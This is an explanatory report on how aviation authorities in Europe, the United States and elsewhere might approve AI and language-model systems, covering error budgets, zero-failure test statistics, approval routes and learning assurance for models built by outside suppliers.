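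False alerts need their own limit. MITRE simulated alerts for instructions to hold short of a runway, using recordings from New York's Kennedy airport. Of 199 complete readbacks, 18 (9%) would have triggered a false alert. At that rate, the example airport would have about 270 false alerts a day, compared with 30 genuine readback errors. MITRE used an older speech recogniser and noted that better ones existed, so a modern model could do much better. But the false-alert rate would have to fall to about 1% before false alerts stopped outnumbering genuine errors.

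"Error" also needs a definition. Chen and colleagues looked at 150 exchanges between pilots and ground controllers at Kennedy and found only three in which the controller insisted on a correct readback. Pilots changed the order of items, left out the direction of a turn or shortened a frequency, and controllers accepted these readbacks. If a model raised an alert for every difference in wording, users would soon ignore its alerts.

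The assessment can now turn the listener's errors into requirements that someone can test:

> Within its operational design domain, the system shall miss no more than 10% of the wrong readbacks that the controller does not correct. It shall raise a false alert on no more than 1% of correct readbacks. It shall display each alert within two seconds of the end of the readback.

### How many error-free tests a requirement needs

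Suppose a model has a true error rate of *p* and a tester gives it *n* independent cases. The chance that it gets every one right is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The tester wants a perfect score to be unlikely if the model is really this bad. For 95% confidence, that chance should be at most 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so

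*n* ≈ 3/*p*.

Medicine uses the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, credits it to the statistician Hanley, who wrote the 1983 paper *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* A surgeon with no complications in 30 operations can only conclude that the complication rate is probably below about 10%.

The last column of the table shows how long the example airport would take to produce enough critical instructions.

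| Error rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed | Time at 3,000 instructions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 333 | 1,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 2.7 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 2,700 years |

A perfect score on a 1,000-item test therefore only shows that the error rate is probably below one in 333. The listener could still make nine errors a day. One error in the test raises the number of trials needed from about 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*.

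The rule becomes too cautious if an applicant tests separately for omissions, wrong values and inventions and then adds up the three limits, because the total is higher than 95% confidence requires. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes this criticism and proposes another formula. A simpler remedy is to count all serious errors together on one test set.

EASA also wants a margin for the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error rates on its development data and on new data. Developers can bound this gap mathematically from the model's complexity, but for a network with billions of weights the bound is usually too loose to be useful. They can instead measure performance on held-back data, and then the 3/*p* rule applies again.

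Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which gives an average time to failure of about ten billion hours. Testing one unit would take more than 1.1 million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 units at once would still take 114 years.

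Butler and Finelli also examined whether developers could show a low enough failure rate sooner by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. For one program, they calculated that developers would have to fix 23 bugs before the predicted rate was low enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that scientific grounds support only relatively modest claims of reliability.

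Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that reliability figures are important for showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and that they can be obtained in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. A developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

Butler and Finelli themselves found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. The chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is

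1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷᵗ ≈ *K* × *t* × *p*,

where *K* is the number of inputs per hour. A flight-control computer with ten inputs a second needs a tiny *p*, but the flight-deck assistant may not. Suppose crews use it once in 1,000 flight hours, and the assessor rates a misleading summary as hazardous, with a target of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Then

*p* = 10⁻⁷ × 1,000 = 10⁻⁴ per summary,

and the test needs 30,000 summaries without a serious error.

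A computer could produce those summaries in days. But someone must also check whether each one is right, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than running the system. At ten minutes per summary, the checking would take 5,000 hours, which is expensive but possible, unlike a million years.

### What breaks the arithmetic

The rule assumes independent trials, and recordings from an airport are rarely independent. Suppose a test set has 1,000 readbacks from 20 pilots, with 50 from each. If the model struggles with one pilot's accent, it will probably fail on many of that pilot's calls. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of cases per group and *r* measures how alike the results within a group are. With *r* = 0.1,

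1,000 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 169.

The test is then equivalent to about 169 independent cases, so a perfect score rules out only error rates above about one in 56. Computer-generated calls have the same weakness. A developer can produce 600,000 of them overnight, but if they all use the same few synthetic voices, they may contain little more information than a much smaller set.

A sample also has to resemble the traffic that the system will handle. MITRE collected its Kennedy test recordings at the same time as the Kennedy recordings in its training data, so its results are good evidence about Kennedy under those conditions and weaker evidence about anywhere else. *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, a US government study by the Volpe Center, covered more than 48 hours of speech from twelve towers and found that pilots read back short instructions more accurately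 than long ones. An airport with complicated taxi routes would therefore probably have more wrong readbacks than one with simple routes, and testing a listener at the simple airport would cover few of the hard cases.

Even in a representative sample, an average error rate can hide cases where the model fails much more often. Suppose pilots with an unfamiliar accent make 2% of calls, and the model fails on one in 25 of those calls but one in 5,000 of the rest. The overall error rate is about one in 1,000, although the model fails 200 times as often on calls from these pilots as on other calls. EASA cautions that its suggested error estimates are averages, and advises applicants to find the parts of the operational design domain where errors cluster, then limit the system's use or add protection there.

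Rare events cause a different shortage, because only about ten of 1,000 ordinary readbacks will be wrong. If the listener catches all ten, the tester can rule out only miss rates above 26%, however well the listener did on the other 990. Actors can record hundreds of wrong readbacks, but people reading a script in a quiet room may not sound like a tired crew on a congested frequency, so it makes sense to report results for staged and natural readbacks separately.

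Testing also has to start again after every change to the model. EASA lists sensitivity to model updates as one way AI differs from conventional software. The new version may be better on average and still fail on calls that the old one handled. A supplier that releases a version every three months will replace the model before a 100-day test has finished. A new prompt also requires a new test, because it can change the output as much as new weights can. Developers who correct the errors and rerun the same 1,000 items have fitted the system to the test, so a perfect score on the second run is much weaker evidence than one on the first.

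### Asking less of the model

Engineers reasonably argue that nobody should require a model to achieve one error in a billion, because the system around it can catch errors and limits on its authority can keep the remaining ones from doing harm. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report, examined this approach, including monitoring during operation and planned responses to problems. It still concluded that safe use in critical systems needs significant advances in assurance and certification.

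How often the taxi listener may miss a wrong readback depends on whether a controller is still checking. If it replaced the controller's check and the airport allowed no more than one missed wrong readback a year, it could miss only one in 10,950. The test would then need about 33,000 wrong readbacks, as many as the airport has in three years. If the controller still listens and the model is an extra check, it may miss one in ten, and the test needs about 30 wrong readbacks, all of which the model must catch.

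The 30 test errors should be ones that real controllers failed to correct. Controllers tend to miss readbacks that are garbled or rushed, and the listener may find the same calls difficult. If it misses 10% of all wrong readbacks but 20% of those that controllers miss, 876 a year get past both, rather than the 438 expected if it missed 10% of those too. Uncorrected errors occur in about 0.4% of instructions, so someone would have to go through roughly 7,500 recorded exchanges to find 30. This would take a small team a few weeks and give much better evidence than a large test on easy readbacks.

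The controller also has to keep listening for wrong readbacks. If the listening model misses half of them, and controllers rely on it so much that their own miss rate doubles from 40% to 80%, the combined miss rate is 40%, the same as it was without the model.

Limiting the model's authority helps much less when the person checking its output does not see the source. The flight-deck assistant decides nothing, but a crew that reads only the summary cannot notice that it omits a closure. If the crew reliably opens the original notices for the chosen airport before committing to it, the assessor might rate the effect as major instead of hazardous. The target would then be 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, or one misleading summary in 100, and 300 error-free summaries would be enough. If the crew has no time to open the notices, 30,000 are still needed. Similarly, for the mechanic, a crack the model misses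 has little effect if the full manual inspection goes ahead anyway.

For now, applicants for the most critical uses have to win this argument or go without approval in Europe. EASA's concept paper initially accepts no AI component that needs software level A or B, or the two most demanding levels for air traffic systems. It also bars applicants from assigning a lower level to individual items inside the AI component. EASA told Halldale that its 2025 rule proposal likewise limits how critical AI systems may be at first. It expects to revisit the limit in the concept paper as experience grows.

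Research has gone beyond that limit. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), an FAA-sponsored report, builds a structured safety argument for a level A system that uses AI to align an aircraft with a runway. The system is an example devised to try out the method, and aligning with a runway is a far narrower task than understanding whatever a pilot might say.

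## Finding the approval route in Europe, the United States and elsewhere

The authority that judges an error budget, and the other evidence it expects, depend on where the system runs and who uses it. The table shows the main routes. EASA intends to amend every European regulation in the table for AI, according to *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its rulemaking.

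| Route | European rule | Who approves in Europe | In the United States | Evidence usually required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified airborne equipment | Regulation 748/2012, with certification specifications for the type of aircraft | EASA | The FAA certifies it, under parts 21 and 25 of its regulations for large aeroplanes | Safety assessment, development assurance to the assigned level, ground and flight tests |
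| Air traffic ground equipment | Regulation 2023/1768 | EASA, for equipment that helps separate aircraft or prevent collisions; for much of the rest, the maker or the service provider declares compliance | The FAA buys, approves and operates most of it | Compliance with technical specifications, software assurance, site tests |
| Change to an air traffic service | Regulation 2017/373 | The national authority, if it decides to review the change | The FAA, under its own safety management system | The provider's safety assessment, covering people and procedures as well as equipment |
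| Electronic flight bag application | Regulation 965/2012 | Usually the airline's national authority | The FAA authorises the airline to use it | Risk assessment, human-factors assessment, procedures, crew training |
| Tool inside an approved maintenance organisation | Regulation 1321/2014 | Usually the national authority, which approves the organisation and its procedures | The FAA, which certificates the repair station | Procedures for using and checking the tool, staff competence, current manuals |

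The taxi listener would need two of these approvals in Europe. EASA would probably have to certify the equipment, because it is meant to prevent collisions. The air traffic provider would also have to assess the change to its service, including what controllers do when the listener fails. The national authority could review that assessment.

An approval route is harder to find for the flight-deck assistant. Crews already carry charts and documents on tablets known as electronic flight bags, and a tablet app is much cheaper to approve than equipment built into the aircraft. But the European air operations rules allow an app only if its malfunction or misuse would have at most a minor effect. The assistant does not qualify, because a summary that leaves out a runway closure could have a major or hazardous effect. Certifying it as aircraft equipment would not help if the effect is hazardous,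 because a hazardous effect normally requires level B, and EASA does not yet accept AI at levels A and B.

The developer could try to certify the assistant at level C by showing that the effect is no worse than major, for example because crews always open the original notices. Alternatively, it could drop the summary and only sort the notices by likely relevance, still showing every one in full. This would save the crew less time, but an authority might well rate the effect of a bad ordering as minor.

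The maintenance assistant has the easiest route to approval because authorities do not normally certify each tool that an approved organisation uses. Under EASA's proposed filter, whether the assistant needs qualification would depend on whether people fully and independently verify its output. The easier route may be one reason companies report the most practical use in maintenance.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

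The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Companies that make toys or lifts containing such systems must follow the Act directly and use CE marking to declare that their products meet EU law. Some industry guides assume that the same applies to aviation. For example, *EASA AI Trustworthiness Framework for Aviation*, a guide from the vendor iFactory, states that all high-risk aviation AI systems need CE marking and an EU declaration of conformity before deployment.

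The legal text does not support this. Annex I of the Act sorts product laws into two lists. Section A covers toys, lifts and similar goods. Section B covers products with their own approval systems, such as cars, trains and ships. Under Article 2(2), as amended in July by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in Section B products: those on classification, real-world testing, amendments to other laws, transitional arrangements and review. The articles on CE marking and the declaration of conformity do not apply.

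The aviation entry in Section B of *Annex I*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers only unmanned aircraft and their engines, propellers, parts and remote-control equipment. Read literally, neither list includes an airliner's flight-deck assistant or a control tower's listening system.

The Act affects those systems through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. *EU AI Act* requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components. Because this duty falls on the Commission, applicants do not have to meet the requirements until they appear in an aviation rule. EASA and the national authorities will then check compliance as they do for any other rule. The phrase "take into account" also lets the Commission adapt the requirements. For example, it could decide that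 existing development assurance already covers much of the documentation the Act requires.

Article 108 originally covered rules on airworthiness, air traffic services and unmanned aircraft. The July regulation extended the same duty to seven more articles of the basic regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the change as narrow, and the European Union calls it a technical correction. It still matters for the flight-deck assistant because the added articles include those on air operations, which are the legal basis for the electronic flight bag rules.

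Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026. The Act's high-risk rules for Annex I products apply from 2 August 2028, but CE marking will still not apply to aviation then.

An applicant also needs to know whether its system is a safety component. Under the European Union's new definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience are exempt unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The listener qualifies because of its purpose. The flight-deck assistant would qualify even if its vendor called it "user assistance", because leaving out a closure could endanger the aircraft. A maintenance assistant that looks for cracks would also qualify, but one that only books hangar space probably would not.

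The Article 108 route has a drawback for companies that build on someone else's model. In other industries, Article 25 requires the developer of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier will provide. This requirement does not carry over to aviation, because Article 108 refers only to Section 2 of Chapter III of the Act and Article 25 is in Section 3. Another part of the Act still requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give developers some documentation, but an aviation company that needs more will have to negotiate for it.

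### What EASA has proposed so far

In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first attempt to turn the high-risk requirements into aviation rules. The notice is a consultation draft and has no legal force. EASA presents it as a set of detailed specifications that should work first in the areas Article 108 names and later in the rest of aviation.

Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA's draft covers AI levels 1 and 2 and sets requirements on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It applies to systems trained on labelled examples (supervised learning) or unlabelled ones (unsupervised learning). AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that EASA wants to encourage controlled experiments with AI in lower-risk uses.

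EASA left generative AI, including large multimodal models, for a later stage. One likely reason is that it based the rulemaking on its 2024 concept paper, which it wrote mainly with task-specific models in mind. EASA also classifies language models as "hybrid AI", which mixes machine learning with reasoning from explicit knowledge, according to Waller's slides. Many engineers would disagree, because a language model is a neural network trained on data. But this classification puts language models outside a draft written for supervised and unsupervised learning.

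So even if EASA adopted the draft unchanged, a company with a large multimodal model could not simply follow it. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026 but had not published it as of September.

EASA's guidance has moved faster than its rules. In June, EASA opened Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper for comment until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and knowledge), level 3 systems and, according to the website mefby, generative language models. It is the last concept paper in EASA's current AI roadmap. A concept paper is not binding, but applicants can use it to see what the agency is likely to ask for.

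Until the rules are ready, EASA handles applications case by case. It can write special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design feature that existing rules do not cover. It can also open a Certification Review Item to work through a particular problem with the applicant. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA had already used this approach with several manufacturers and equipment suppliers, and they expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

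For these early applications, EASA excluded levels A and B and would initially accept only models developed by supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. A large model might not meet the supervised learning condition. Its fine-tuning often uses labelled examples, but most researchers class its pretraining as self-supervised learning. An applicant should ask EASA about this before paying for any assurance work, because the answer could rule out the model.

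### Credit for net safety benefit

A fixed limit on errors can block a system that would make flying safer. One proposal is to credit net safety benefit by weighing the accidents a system would prevent against those it could cause.

Suppose crews who read the notices themselves overlook an important runway closure in one diversion out of 50, and a summary from the flight-deck assistant misleads them in one out of 1,000. Crews with the assistant would be wrong 20 times less often. The assistant would still fail the error budget's limit of one in 10,000 for a hazardous effect, but refusing approval would leave passengers exposed to the larger risk.

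This argument depends heavily on the one-in-50 figure, and a company seeking credit has an incentive to choose a high one. The benefit could also shrink after approval if crews came to rely on the summary and stopped opening the notices. The assistant might also introduce errors that crews rarely make, such as reporting a closure that does not exist.

An authority could reasonably ask the applicant to measure the crews' own error rate in a simulator, using the same airports and time pressure, and to keep checking it in service. EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 does not mention such credit, so an applicant should get the agency's written agreement before relying on it.

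### The FAA's roadmap and issue papers

American policy starts with the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024. The roadmap referred to an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but its approach is based on aviation regulations that the revocation did not change.

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for "learned" AI, meaning models that stay fixed in service. Those regulations require equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, but applicants lack an accepted way to show this for a neural network. The FAA treats "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, as a research topic and a lower priority.

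One possible method is to argue that the system has three "overarching properties". Intent means the developer has correctly defined what the system should do. Correctness means the system does it. Innocuity means anything else in the system causes no unacceptable harm. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. It is especially difficult to show for a large general-purpose model, which has many abilities it doesn't need.

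The roadmap mentions large language models mainly as tools for engineers, for example to check that requirements trace to code, and warns that they can invent material. The FAA planned to look more closely at neural networks that replace slow calculations, monitors that recognise features in images, and systems that perceive their surroundings. None of these is a language model, so an applicant with a flight-deck assistant would find no policy written for it here either.

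That applicant could still ask for an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and an applicant set out a new certification problem, their positions on it and the solution they agree on. The FAA wants companies to begin with low-risk functions and to contact it early. It then plans to generalise from several issue papers on similar uses to a position paper, and eventually to an advisory circular, its usual form of public guidance. The roadmap scheduled the first position papers for early 2026 and gave no date for the circulars.

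The FAA thought authorities might agree on methods for high-criticality AI within three to five years, that is, between 2027 and 2029. The agency's 2026 report on safety-critical airborne systems suggests this estimate was optimistic.

### What the Collins case settled

The most useful precedent is the Collins Aerospace neural network that recommends a cruise altitude. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that Collins and the FAA chose this advisory function as a low-risk trial so that both could concentrate on what evidence a neural network needs.

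Collins began with a white paper that described the network's architecture, intended use and operational design domain, and explained how the company had collected the data and trained the network. The paper also gave test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability. The FAA reviewed this material and agreed with Collins on a means of compliance, which they recorded in an approved issue paper. The agreement applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment.

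The case shows that an applicant can get a neural network approved through the existing American process without waiting for new regulations. It also shows that the process does not relax its requirements when the network is only a small part of a larger program.

A company with a flight-deck assistant could follow the same procedure, but it would struggle to supply the same evidence. It may not know the architecture of a model it has bought, and it cannot describe the pretraining data if the supplier keeps them secret. When testing the model, it would also have no single correct summary to compare the output with.

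The FAA has also told industry which properties of a trained model it wants applicants to measure. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six:

- precision, or how closely the outputs match the expected ones
- behaviour, both inside and outside the operational design domain
- expected error in use
- the level of confidence in the model's output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- data completeness, or how well the data cover the valid inputs

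Sensitivity is much harder to test when the input is language. For the cruise-altitude network, an engineer can change the aircraft's weight slightly and check that the recommended altitude does not jump. Adding the word "not" to a runway notice should change the summary completely, but reordering the notices should not change its content. The applicant therefore has to specify which input changes should affect the output before testing the model.

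### When the FAA regulates itself

In Europe, the authority that oversees air traffic control is separate from the organisation that provides it, but in the United States the FAA does both jobs. A company selling American towers a system that listens to taxi instructions would deal with the FAA mostly as its customer.

This arrangement is practical because the FAA holds the recordings a developer needs and can try the system in its own towers. It also raises a concern about conflict of interest, because the FAA wants the system to reduce its controllers' workload and also decides whether it is safe.

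The 2024 roadmap offers little help with such a system because it focuses on aircraft and related systems. It mentions that AI might make air traffic services safer but leaves out AI for using airspace more efficiently. The FAA said it was developing a separate strategy for its own wider use of AI.

The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), the FAA's parent department, has since issued a policy on internal AI use. The policy is dated 26 August, although its text still has a placeholder, "JULY XX, 2026", for the effective date. It covers AI that the department's staff use on its systems and excludes AI that regulated companies use or develop. It would therefore apply to a listener used by FAA controllers, but not to an airline's flight-deck assistant or a repair station's maintenance assistant.

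The department's chief data and AI officer reviews and approves new and high-impact uses for most of the department, but delegates approval of FAA uses to the FAA because it has independent legal powers. The policy therefore does not require anyone outside the FAA to approve a control tower system. It requires human oversight at every stage and monitoring for accuracy, but sets no error rates or assurance levels.

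Under its record-keeping rules, the U.S. Department of Transportation will delete generative AI prompts and outputs after seven days unless staff have moved them to an official records system. Investigators may need the listener's transcripts and alerts months after an accident or runway incursion, so the FAA would have to classify them as official records from the start.

### Britain, China and ICAO

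ICAO sets international standards, which countries put into their own law. It does not approve products, so an applicant cannot go to ICAO for a single worldwide approval.

Britain left the EASA system at the end of 2020, and the EU AI Act does not govern its Civil Aviation Authority. But many British aviation rules still resemble the European ones because they began as EU law. A developer should ask the authority which parts of an EASA evidence package it would accept.

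The blog post *Europe Regulates, America Bills, China Pilots* reports that China's aviation regulator published a policy in November 2025 to promote AI in civil aviation, with 42 typical uses in areas such as flight safety, maintenance and airport operations. It also reports that airlines and airports in places including Shenzhen and Xinjiang are trying out language models that answer questions from flight crew manuals and lists of equipment an aircraft may fly without. These trials are offline and advisory. The policy is meant to encourage AI use and is not a method for approving it. The post is not reliable on every point. For instance, it wrongly treats one failure in a billion hours as a requirement of DO-178C.

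### Standards first or applications first

Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European strategy "standards-first" and the American one "applications-first". EASA wants general guidance in place before it approves the first systems, while the FAA wants to learn from real projects before writing general guidance.

The European approach lets a company know what evidence it will need before it spends money on development. It also helps authorities treat competitors equally, and it favours small companies that cannot afford a long negotiation. But the approach is slow. Lufthansa presented a maintenance assistant based on a language model in August 2025, three months before EASA published a draft that put off covering such models.

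The FAA argues that AI methods and uses vary too much for a single guideline on evidence to work. Working on real projects should also show which kinds of evidence are informative. But the FAA concedes that uncertainty about acceptable methods discourages companies from entering the market. An agreement tailored to one company's network may also be of little use to the next applicant.

For large multimodal models, the American approach seems the better way to start, provided the first functions are low-risk and the FAA publishes what it learns. Nobody yet knows which tests of these models best predict errors in service, so a detailed standard written now could make applicants collect the wrong evidence. The argument for common standards gets stronger as the possible harm increases, because an authority should not work out its safety limits while negotiating with a company eager to sell.

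In practice, the two strategies overlap. EASA already deals with early applicants individually, and the FAA supports work on industry standards. EASA worries that the planned joint standard for machine learning will come too late for the European rulemaking. The FAA thinks the standard puts too much emphasis on the development process and not enough on evaluating the finished model.

The FAA's preference could help a company that buys a model. The company has no records of how the supplier chose the pretraining data, but it can test the finished model as thoroughly as it likes. The FAA's roadmap suggests that industry write a standard for validating algorithms as black boxes, using only their inputs and outputs, for uses where that is enough. EASA expects developers to document the whole process from data collection to the final model, which the buyer of a closed model may be unable to do.

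The two authorities also differ in how they describe AI. EASA writes of "trustworthiness" and human-AI teams, and gives a virtual co-pilot as an example of level 2B. The FAA avoids mentioning trust in AI and insists that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a co-pilot. It is concerned that people who think of a system as a colleague may lose track of who is responsible for its errors, or expect it to fail as a person would. The FAA is likely to object if a company markets its assistant as a "digital co-pilot".

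The FAA and EASA also differ on ethics. The FAA's roadmap covers bias only where it affects safety, which would include a listener that makes more errors with some accents. Waller's slides show that EASA's ethics assessment also covers privacy, effects on society and the loss of human skills. A European applicant may therefore have to explain how controllers will remain able to catch wrong readbacks themselves, though American reviewers might raise the same issue under human factors.

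Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that companies may have to certify the same system twice if the authorities do not align their requirements, and that the cost could make the system uneconomic. They recommend joint trial projects and fuller use of the US–EU safety agreement, under which each side can accept the other's findings. They also advise companies to build modular AI components that can satisfy the stricter authority on each point. For a large model, the company would need to keep full records of the fine-tuning, prompts and tests, which it controls, and secure access to the supplier's records before signing the contract.

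## Assuring the training data and a model built by someone else

A company needs to know which records an authority will want before it can negotiate for them with a supplier. In Europe, learning assurance determines which records are needed. It is EASA's extension of development assurance to systems that learn from data. EASA defines it as planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting AI component must also meet its requirements, generalise to new inputs and stay reliable in difficult conditions.

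The method suits a developer who collects the data and trains the model. A company could use it to build the taxi listener around its own small speech model, and that example shows the purpose of each step. Several of the steps don't work for a large multimodal model from a supplier.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers draw conventional development as a V. They work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests of larger and larger pieces. EASA puts two Vs side by side to make a W. For the listener, the steps would be:

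1. The developers write requirements for the AI part and its data, and define the operational design domain (ODD).
2. They collect tower recordings, and people label each one with the correct call sign, route, holding point and runway.
3. They clean the recordings and divide them into a training set to adjust the weights, a validation set to compare candidate models, and a test set that they keep back.
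4. They choose an architecture, train the model, and record the settings and results.
5. They run the trained model on the test set, check it against the requirements, and try noisy and unusual calls.
6. They convert the model into a form that the tower's computer can run.
7. They repeat the tests on that computer, first with the AI part alone and then with the radio feed and display connected.
8. They confirm that the tests covered every requirement and the whole ODD.

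Steps 2 to 5 form the first V, and steps 6 and 7 form the second. Ordinary development assurance still covers the wider system, so the company needs evidence from it as well as from these steps.

If the model fails at step 5, the developers may return to an earlier step to collect more recordings or change the training settings. EASA warns that this can invalidate the test set, so they may need a new one.

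### Evidence about the data

EASA expects the developer to set quality requirements for each type of data. These cover accuracy, resolution, labels, origin, protection against corruption, and whether the data are recent enough for the intended use. For speech and language systems, the requirements should also cover users' different accents.

The developer must be able to trace every item of training data to its source and repeat every operation on it. If a technician deleted all recordings below a certain volume, for example, a reviewer with a good record could ask whether this also removed most of the quiet speakers.

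The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that anyone using pilots' data should have the pilots' collective consent, and that manufacturers should not pool the data for commercial purposes. A company that plans to train a model on years of radio calls should settle both issues before designing it.

Completeness and representativeness are the hardest data properties to show. A data set is complete if it covers the whole ODD, and representative if its contents follow the same distribution as real operations. One method in EASA's guidance is to divide the ODD into boxes and count the examples in each. If the listener's ODD has six parameters, such as speech rate and background noise, and the developer divides each into five bands, there are

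5⁶ = 15,625 boxes.

Many combinations of all six parameters will have no examples even after months of recording. For the tests, EASA asks for coverage of every pair of parameters, which is much easier. Six parameters make 15 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 375 in total. The weakness of testing pairs is that the model might handle fast speech with overlapping calls, and fast speech with an unfamiliar accent, but fail when all three occur together.

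The European research project MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) looked for practical ways to meet the objectives on data, generalisation and robustness. It did not produce a universal test of data completeness. EASA reports that MLEAP found developers must assess completeness case by case with several methods, and that most cases need extensive expert work and judgement.

One of MLEAP's methods, principal component analysis, reduces the many numbers describing each item to two or three, which an engineer can plot. An empty area on the plot may indicate missing data. Another method measures how similar the items in the training and test sets are. A third uses entropy, a measure of complexity, to find regions that probably have too little data.

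These methods would help with the listener, but they have limits with language. If an engineer plotted the embeddings of thousands of radio calls, an area of the plot could be empty only because nobody talks that way. "Cross runway two seven" and "hold short of runway two seven" may also sit close together on the plot, although confusing them could cause a collision, so someone who knows the job still has to decide which differences matter.

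### Evidence about generalisation and robustness

EASA asks for a quantified limit on the generalisation gap between development and service. One established limit depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of examples that the family could sort into two classes in every possible way. If *d* is the VC dimension, *n* is the number of independent training examples and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, then

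gap < √[(*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*].

Suppose the small speech model has a VC dimension of 10,000, and the developer trains it on a million recordings and accepts a 5% chance of being wrong. The gap could then be as large as

√[(10,000 × ln 200 + ln 20) / 1,000,000] ≈ 0.23.

A model with a 1% error rate in training could therefore have a 24% error rate in service. To limit the gap between the two rates to one percentage point, the developer would need about 1.2 billion recordings, or more than 1,100 years of critical taxi instructions at the example airport. With a VC dimension of a billion, the developer would need about 124 trillion recordings.

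Real models usually generalise far better than this formula guarantees, and EASA lets applicants derive a limit from a large test set instead. A buyer can use this method without knowing how the supplier trained the model.

EASA also separates stability from robustness. A stable model gives much the same output when the input changes slightly, for example when the same radio call has a little more static. A robust model still works in adverse conditions. The applicant should test robustness with extreme cases inside the ODD, inputs outside it, and adversarial inputs, which are chosen to make the model fail.

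EASA considers formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of examples, promising, but so far they work only locally. For example, they might prove that the listener's answer stays the same when any small amount of noise is added to one recording, but they cannot prove this for every sentence a pilot might say.

Another objective covers the stability of the learning process. The developer can retrain the model with some of the training data replaced, or from different random weights, and check that the result is similar. This might take a few days for the small speech model. The buyer of a large model cannot repeat the pretraining, and even the supplier may have done it only once because of the cost.

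### Converting the model for its operational computer

A trained model is often too large or slow for the computer that will run it. Engineers may remove parts that contribute little (pruning) or store the weights with fewer digits (quantisation). Such changes can alter the model's behaviour. EASA treats them as part of the learning process, so the developer has to assess their effect and test the result. Changes that should not affect behaviour, such as converting the file format, still need a check against agreed tolerances.

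A tolerance is easy to set when the output is an altitude but hard when it is text. If the original model gives "two seven" a probability of 50.1% and "two nine" 49.9%, rounding the weights could reverse their order. Because a language model chooses each word based on the previous ones, this change can also alter the rest of the summary. The applicant should therefore compare the meaning of the original and rounded models' outputs on the full test set, as well as the models' internal numbers.

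Large models usually run on graphics processors, and EASA notes that existing guidance for aviation hardware does not cover some of these processors' features, such as complex interference between tasks and timing that varies from run to run. A company might therefore have a well-tested model for the flight-deck assistant but no accepted way to assure the processor it runs on.

### When the supplier keeps the training records

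EASA's 2024 concept paper allows applicants to use models that someone else has trained. The applicant must first assess whether the model's original purpose and conditions match the new use, whether it performs well enough, and whether its documentation and licence are adequate. The applicant then checks that the model's functions suit the system and prepares to deactivate any that the system does not need.

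That last step requires separate functions that can be switched off, which a large multimodal model does not have. The applicant can only restrict its inputs and outputs. It would be more honest to call these restrictions containment than deactivation, and it would be better to agree on this with the authority early.

When an applicant buys a model, EASA applies the data objectives mainly to the applicant's test set and does not ask the applicant to recheck all the supplier's training data. It allows the supplier's documentation to count as evidence on matters such as the training environment, generalisation and the stability of the learning process. If that documentation is inadequate, the applicant must meet those objectives itself, which may be impossible if the supplier keeps its training records secret.

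Fine-tuning gives the company more evidence, but the company also has to prove more. EASA calls it transfer learning and applies nearly all the data and learning objectives to it, as if the company had trained the model itself. The company can document its own 10,000 labelled tower calls very well, but those records explain only a small part of the model's behaviour. The model learned most of the rest, including English, from the supplier's data.

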